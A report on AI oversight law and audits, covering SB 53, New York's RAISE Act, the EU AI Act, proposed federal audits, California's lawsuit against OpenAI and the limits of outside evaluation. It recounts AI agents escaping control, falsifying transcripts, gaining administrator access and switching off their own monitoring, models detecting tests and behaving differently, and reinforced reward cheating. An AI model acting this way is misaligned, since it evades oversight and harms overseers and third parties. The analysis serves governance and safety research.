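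A company may weaken a promise in its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR and Redwood worked under weaker disclosure terms when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, because they needed the company's agreement to disclose redactions.

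SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the top category, so a single penalty is unlikely to change a launch decision, though the publicity might.

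In an early attempt to use SB 53, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law by launching GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without following its own framework (Fortune, 2026). The watchdog needed to prove only that OpenAI hadn't done what it promised, not that the model was dangerous. This makes SB 53 much easier to apply to a company with a specific framework than to one with a vague framework.

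New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies, giving New York a permanent body whose staff can build up expertise.

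### What regulators receive

California's government receives some information that the public does not. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Only officials who need the summaries may read them, and the state's public records law doesn't cover them.

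This part of SB 53 is the most useful for anyone worried about internal deployment, because it covers models that no customer has seen. But officials see only the company's own summary. The law gives them no right to read the underlying tests, run their own or visit the company.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrower than the name suggests. It covers:

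- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, if someone is injured or killed;
- loss of control of a model, if someone is injured or killed;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to bring it out.

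The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only under the last heading, if at all. In favour of counting it, some of the agents falsified their transcripts, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But their behaviour would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents and have an arguable case for not reporting it.

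From January 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The public may then learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the European Union's AI Act, unlike SB 53, has companies send comparable disclosures directly to regulators. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties.

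The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, while the largest penalty for one violation in California is $1 million.

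The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it give the Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model. They also agree to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched and can't find anyone suitable. The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce. The Code doesn't define "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues designed their three access levels to fill that gap. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

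The Commission has the strongest formal inspection powers of any body described here. But they mostly concern models on the European market, so they are of limited use for examining a system that a Californian company uses only for its own research. Officials must also keep what they learn confidential, so European law does more to inform a few experts than to give the wider public the foresight Bostrom wanted.

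### Laws that bring in auditors

Illinois has gone further than California and New York: its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors can ask for evidence that a company has taken the precautions it describes. How much the audits reveal will depend on what auditors are allowed to examine and whether they can report failures plainly.

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, CNBC reports. A registry helps a company find an auditor and helps the public check who that auditor is, but it doesn't force an unwilling company to give auditors access.

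A federal bill would require independent audits of AI developers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have required audits twice a year for AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), with CAISI certifying the auditors. The sponsors later split the draft into several bills and introduced the part about catastrophic risk on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Larger developers would have more duties.

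Fathom, which helped draft the bill, supports the bill's approach to auditing. According to Fathom (2026), the bill sets one standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and lets licensed verifiers compete to develop tests for it. The government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable. This would avoid writing today's tests into law, where they might stay long after researchers had found better ones. But a regulator may discover that a verifier is unreliable only after something has gone wrong. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

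The June draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected it within hours. They reasonably fear that a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones, and that Illinois's audits might never begin. The companies reasonably object that separate audits for every state would take up the time of the few people able to do them. Congress could meet both concerns by making the federal audit a minimum and letting states accept its results.

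On September 17, the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the floor in December. OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports the part on independent verifiers.

### The White House accord

While Congress considered the bill, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with Donald Trump on September 29. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

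1. Internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

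The fourth layer is useful because, under the accord, the directors should hear bad news directly from the evaluator instead of depending on the safety team to pass it on. But they are the company's own directors, and the accord doesn't promise that anyone else will see the report. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose a friendly auditor, give it a narrow task and still claim to have kept its word.

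Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It is neither a law nor a contract with penalties, and it gives no official the power to inspect a company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so they would find it awkward to oppose all compulsory audits later.

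None of these rules reveals much about what a company intends to do:

| What an outsider might want to know | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| How risky are released models? | Published summaries of the company's tests | Reports to the AI Office, and tests by the Commission if it chooses | An outside assessment of the controls |
| How risky are models used only internally? | Confidential summaries to the state | Limited coverage before a model reaches the European market | Controls during training as well as deployment |
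| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | The attorney general can sue if it does not | The Commission can demand documents | An auditor tells a board committee |
| What does it plan to build? | No specific duty | Signatories estimate when they will reach a higher level of risk | No commitment |
| What do its leaders want? | No duty | No duty | No commitment |

The law understandably doesn't require companies to disclose their goals, since a legislature can't do much with a statement of good intentions. Plans would be easier to cover. A law could require each company to provide a confidential forecast of its most capable internal systems over the next year and the safety evidence it expects to need before using them.

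### Investigations after something goes wrong

Investigators can often see more than these laws require companies to disclose, but usually only after an incident. Reuters reported at the end of September that an official at the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and it can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. It normally keeps this material confidential, so the public may learn little of it unless the commission sues or publishes a study.

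California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and sued OpenAI on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people.

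Neither claim alleges a breach of the restructuring agreement that Bonta signed with OpenAI in 2025. The first relies on OpenAI's public statements. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta alleges the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, even though it had assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. If a court finds that OpenAI gave such an assurance about these tests, the company will have to explain why its chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on them.

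This makes voluntary promises somewhat less empty. Nobody can enforce the White House accord as an agreement, but a company that falsely tells customers it has kept the accord's terms might face the same kind of claim.

The suit also alleges that some agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

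The most widely quoted figure comes from Bonta, who called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK explains that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. Bonta's office argues that the true number could be much higher, and told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions about such attacks (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

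OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. In September it had also adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The fact that other companies have the same problem is relevant to how a court should judge OpenAI's carelessness, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people.

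In its nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI's better reply is that somebody has to test whether models can hack, and a company that feared a lawsuit after every escape might test less. The state would need an order that requires safer tests without discouraging testing.

California is seeking such an order, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might count far more, such as one for each person a statement misled. Still, the order and the evidence are likely to matter more than the penalties. In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath, which is how outsiders learned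 from Musk's case that the Safety and Security Committee had delayed releases.

A lawsuit can therefore uncover the emails, drafts and objections that would help show what a company's leaders wanted, which no disclosure law does. But lawsuits are slow, come after the harm, and may discourage companies from reporting incidents. OpenAI reported the 80 incidents itself, and they now appear in a complaint against it. American aviation reduces this problem by shielding pilots from some penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional violations. A similar rule for AI incidents could encourage candour without protecting companies that hide them.

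### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders learn more from documents when employees can explain them. In the autumn of 2026, three OpenAI employees who had done this lost their jobs. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Jasmine Wang also worked on safety.

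OpenAI confirmed on October 1 that it had dismissed three safety researchers. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, OpenAI said on October 9 that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promises to keep working with outside assessors.

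The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter states that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

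Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule on confidential information while telling an evaluator something important about safety, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge, someone would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish the messages if they contain secrets, but it could let a lawyer whom both sides accept read them and publish a short conclusion.

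Wang drew a lesson for the staff who remain: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

### What whistleblower law covers

California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. Retaliation against certain whistleblowers is illegal, and SB 53 extended that protection to some AI employees, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) notes. The protection depends on who reports, what they report and whom they tell.

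SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

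A private evaluator such as METR is not on that list. An employee who takes a warning to an evaluator working on site is therefore probably not protected, though they would be if they took it to the attorney general. California's general whistleblower law covers many more employees and kinds of lawbreaking, but it too protects reports to public bodies and to people inside the company. Federal law offers some immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to report suspected lawbreaking, but only if they tell a government official or a lawyer.

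Korbak's case shows a gap in this protection. The law probably did not protect his conversations with METR in themselves. If he also warned his managers of a danger that met the law's test, it may have protected those warnings, and a court would have to decide whether they contributed to his dismissal. If he showed that they did, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. However, concern about losing a monitoring method might not count as a "specific and substantial" danger, and many of the most useful things an employee could tell an evaluator are less dramatic, such as that a test is unreliable or that nobody reads the alerts.

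European law is broader in some respects. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and in some cases people who go public after the authorities have failed to act. It also lets a company hire a third party to run its internal reporting channel. In principle, that third party could be an independent evaluator, so an employee who told the evaluator about a breach would be using an official channel.

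American lawmakers could get a similar result by adding licensed auditors to the list of protected recipients. Companies reasonably worry that staff would then hand over any secret they liked and call it a safety concern. The law could limit protection to information relevant to the audit and require the auditor to keep it confidential. A company could also do this now by promising in a contract not to punish employees for answering its evaluators' questions in good faith. Such a promise would have helped everyone in the dispute at OpenAI by making the limits of the conversations clear beforehand.

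### Legal duties and voluntary access

The main advantage of a legal duty is that it also binds companies that would rather not take part. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index didn't answer its questionnaire, and METR's four-company exercise let any participant withdraw without the public knowing. A company covered by SB 53 can't opt out of the law's requirements if it dislikes the results. A legal duty also makes outsiders less dependent on a company's goodwill, since the company can't respond to a harsh report by ending audits altogether.

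So far, voluntary access has gone deeper than the access the law requires. No American statute would have required Anthropic to let a METR researcher work inside the company and attack its monitors. Voluntary access can also change quickly, as it did when the Hugging Face investigators persuaded OpenAI to give them a broader set of transcripts. If a statute had listed "transcripts identified by the developer" as the required evidence, OpenAI could have complied by giving them only the first, narrower set.

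The weaker second framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules may be an early sign of box-ticking. Audits could also become box-ticking, with companies preparing neat files for each required question while the real risk shifts to areas nobody is required to inspect.

Lawmakers can reduce this danger by specifying evaluators' rights and letting evaluators choose the tests. A statute could give evaluators the right to draw their own samples, interview staff in private, receive a written reason for every refused request and publish their conclusions. Those rights would stay useful even if models changed completely, whereas a list of required benchmarks might be obsolete within a year. Companies could still offer more than the law required, and evaluators would no longer have to bargain for a private conversation with an employee.

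## How much should a favourable outside report reassure us?

An evaluator who reports no serious problem may have missed one, even with strong legal rights. How much the report should reassure readers depends on how likely the evaluator was to find a serious problem if one existed.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real companies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI company has a serious safety problem, such as agents that can switch off their own monitoring, and that evaluators never raise false alarms. Out of 100 such companies, 20 have the problem and 80 don't.

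Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a problem. An evaluator who catches 30% of problems would expose six of the 20 and give the other 94 companies a clean report. Of those 94, 14 would still have the problem, or about 15%. An evaluator with deeper access who catches 80% would expose 16 and clear 84, of which four, or about 5%, would still have the problem.

If companies keep half of the second evaluator's adverse findings out of the public reports, readers hear about eight problems and see 92 clean reports, 12 of them from companies with the problem. The chance that a company with a clean report has the problem rises to 13%, so readers lose most of what they gained from the deeper access.

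| Chance of a problem before the report | After a clean report, if the evaluator catches 30% | If the evaluator catches 80% | If the evaluator catches 80% and the company hides half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 38% |

A critic and a company can read the same report honestly and still disagree if they started with different estimates of the risk. In the last row, someone who initially thought a problem was 50% likely would still consider it 17% likely after a clean report from the better evaluator.

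False alarms barely affect these figures. If the better evaluator wrongly flagged 10% of sound companies, the chance of a problem after a clean report would still be about 5%. But a third of its adverse reports would be mistaken, which is a good reason to let companies reply to them.

The catch rate, or how often an evaluation finds a flaw that exists, is the hardest number to estimate. Experiments with deliberately planted objectives offer a rough guide, though natural flaws may be easier or harder to detect. Evaluators could help readers by publishing how often their methods find planted flaws.

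### When silence should count against a company

Economists have studied what people should infer when someone with a stake in their decision withholds information. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should assume the missing facts are very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result the same year.

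Suppose every AI company has a safety score, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company can publish its score or keep it private. If they all kept quiet, outsiders would assume each company had the average score, 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent companies would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the worst companies had nothing to gain by publishing.

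The argument fails if outsiders don't know whether a company has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave this as one reason managers might withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't help competitors. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops the idea. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether managers have bad news or no news, so some managers with bad news can safely withhold it.

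Suppose half of the companies in the example never ran the test. Companies that scored above about 41 would publish, and the rest would stay silent, leaving outsiders unable to tell them from companies with no result. Outsiders would then rate every silent company at about 41, even one that scored 5. If only a tenth of the companies hadn't run the test, the cut-off would fall to about 24. So even when outsiders can't see a company's results, they can make silence less attractive by finding out which tests it has run.

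#### Chosen scopes

When a company and an evaluator agree on a narrow set of questions, readers can't tell why a subject was left out. The company may not have had time to study it, or may have already known the answer was bad. Readers have more reason to be suspicious if the evaluator reports that it asked to examine the subject and the company refused.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a MINT Research newsletter, reports that OpenAI's own account that day did address this. OpenAI disclosed that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and wrote that "This behavior was subsequently reinforced". OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but no outsider could tell readers what the account left out.

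The timing of a decision not to publish also matters. Nobody published a score from AVERI's test of Google's Gemini model. If the two organisations agreed before the test not to publish one, readers can't infer anything about the result, because a good score would have stayed private too. If they decided afterwards, readers would have reason to suspect a bad score.

#### Unreported redactions

Apollo's right to disclose harmful redactions, which METR and Redwood lacked in their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, removes some of this uncertainty.

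Even a known redaction doesn't justify assuming the worst, because Milgrom's result holds only if disclosure does the company no harm. A company may remove a flattering detail because rivals could use it. The evaluator can help by stating whether the missing material would make readers more worried. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as they do under some financial auditing standards.

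### Models that recognise tests

An evaluator who hides nothing can still be wrong if a model behaves differently during testing. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 746 transcripts in total. Given one of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best, so models released since may well do better.

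The researchers tested the models' ability by asking them directly, so the results don't show how often models consider whether they're being tested when nobody asks, or whether doing so changes their behaviour. The transcripts also affected the scores, because all the models, including those outside the Claude family, tended to judge transcripts written by Claude as more like real use.

The evidence on whether models act on such suspicions is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an OpenAI and Apollo experiment in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites later work on open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.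 A model that recognises a test could also behave worse, if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

If dangerous models behave well when they recognise a test, the evaluator will catch fewer of them. Suppose half of the models with a serious problem recognise the test, and the evaluator catches 10% of those and 80% of the others, or 45% overall. In the earlier example, the chance of a problem after a clean report would then be 12%, nearly as high as when the company hid half of the findings.

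More realistic tests can help, up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that if a suspicious-looking test task also comes up in real use, it should look just as suspicious there, so the test would still be a fair guide to behaviour. This doesn't work for high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models, because a model has good reason to think such a task is a test. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam went further, writing in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

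### Results that do not carry over to real use

A test can also mislead when the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world. Some tests don't measure what they are supposed to. For instance, a model may use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly without having the skill the question is meant to test.

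Other tests miss the conditions in which harm occurs. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. Testers also can't anticipate everything users will try. Other researchers got past models' safety training by rewording harmful requests in the past tense.

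A finding can be correct about one model and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen:

- An auditor examines the company's best-known product while a riskier model runs internally.
- The company gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter after the audit.
- Two components are safe separately but dangerous when an agent combines them.
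- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the weights are not.

These errors are one reason to date every conclusion and state which version of the system it covers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a conclusion should lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions stops being true. Some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks.

Test results are still useful evidence, although Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that they apply outside the specific settings of a test. He also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they aren't doing so to pursue some very long-term goal. That is reassuring about one of the worst possibilities, but the Hugging Face attack showed that models can still go beyond their instructions.

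### More records than people can read

Deeper access can give evaluators more material than they can use. A million-token transcript is roughly 750,000 words and takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working ten hours a day for six days could read three such transcripts. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300, so they relied on error-prone AI agents.

Random sampling works well for finding common problems. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen records and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the records contain a problem they would have recognised. But sampling easily misses rare problems, such as the few training examples that could plant a hidden loyalty, and a single successful act of sabotage could matter more than all the harmless records. Evaluators therefore also need to search for bad records, which requires guessing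 what they look like.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Chains of thought make these searches easier when models write down what they are doing, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite a study of models that don't reason in writing before answering. These models mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware of it. Li and colleagues treat the frequency of such remarks as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests.

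Training can also make written reasoning less informative. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo Research described in July how this could happen unintentionally. A developer might notice alarming reasoning partway through training and add examples of nicer reasoning. The alarming reasoning returns, so the developer adds more examples. Each correction may be reasonable, but after enough of them the result is "hard to distinguish from training directly against the CoT" (chain of thought).

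An evaluator who tests only the finished model would see the clean reasoning but none of the corrections. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to examine the checkpoints, the training data and the developer's response to each warning sign. In its research on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, an earlier checkpoint in one scenario sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late one did so 87% of the time.

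### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell a brief test from a thorough investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by AVERI and co-authors from many other organisations, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. These levels describe how much confidence an audit supports, unlike Charnock and colleagues' three access levels, which describe what an evaluator may use.

| Assurance level | Time and rough cost | Access | Example of a conclusion it could support | What it could still miss |
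|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with chains of thought and with filters on or off; some documents and interviews; the company's written statements | The evaluator found no evidence, in three weeks of queries, that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
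| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing power and decisions; full safety cases; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules for one launch | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All model internals and training data; continuous monitoring; internal messages about safety; any relevant employee or decision | The company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
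| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; checks on the chips; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for leading AI systems and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the earliest audits at the first level.

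The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At the first level, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At the second, they gather most of the evidence themselves but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels are meant to deal with deliberate deception. At the third level, funding for the audit must also come from someone other than the company.

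By this standard, OpenAI's November pilots don't reach the second level. Apollo's pilot lasts long enough and includes training records, but the announced terms don't provide for interviews across departments or records of how the company makes decisions. Even a very favourable report from Apollo would therefore support only modest confidence in OpenAI as a whole, though this doesn't weaken Apollo's conclusions about its four claims.

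Brundage and colleagues don't estimate what share of problems an audit at each level would catch, and nobody has the data to do so. The levels are therefore more useful for identifying what an audit could not have found than for calculating how much risk remains.

### The charge of false reassurance

Critics can fairly object that limited audits make companies look safer than anyone has shown them to be. Financial auditing has long had a similar problem, called the expectations gap. The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors while they were committing fraud. In AI, people have already mistaken METR's informal tests of GPT-4 for an audit.

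Overestimating an evaluator can leave the public less safe than having no audit. In the earlier example, a favourable report from the weaker evaluator should lower the estimated chance of a problem from 20% to 15%, but a reader who assumes that the evaluator would catch 80% of problems will lower it to 5%. Suppose a regulator demands extra precautions whenever its estimate is above 10%. It would demand them without a report and should still demand them after this one, but it will drop them if it makes the same mistake as that reader.

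Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can turn into box-ticking, and they concede that work at their first level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

They reply that a limited audit still provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's assessment of itself, and that better audits have to develop from limited ones. Evaluators need practice, and few people have any. Early agreements about access and publication also influence what later laws can realistically demand. A weak audit can do good even when its clean reports give little reassurance. In the example, the weaker evaluator still found six serious problems in 100 companies, which those companies could then fix.

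METR went from those informal tests to examining four companies' internal models three years later, which supports this reply. But practice can make evaluators more skilful without making them more independent. Financial auditors have had much longer to practise, and they still struggle with conflicts of interest and a focus on procedure, even after the reforms that followed Enron.

The reply is therefore most convincing when each audit goes deeper than the last and evaluators prominently state the limits of their work. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level, its scope and anything the auditor excluded or could not see. A company would find it hard to exaggerate a finding as specific as "in three weeks of queries, we found no sign of this particular danger" in its publicity.
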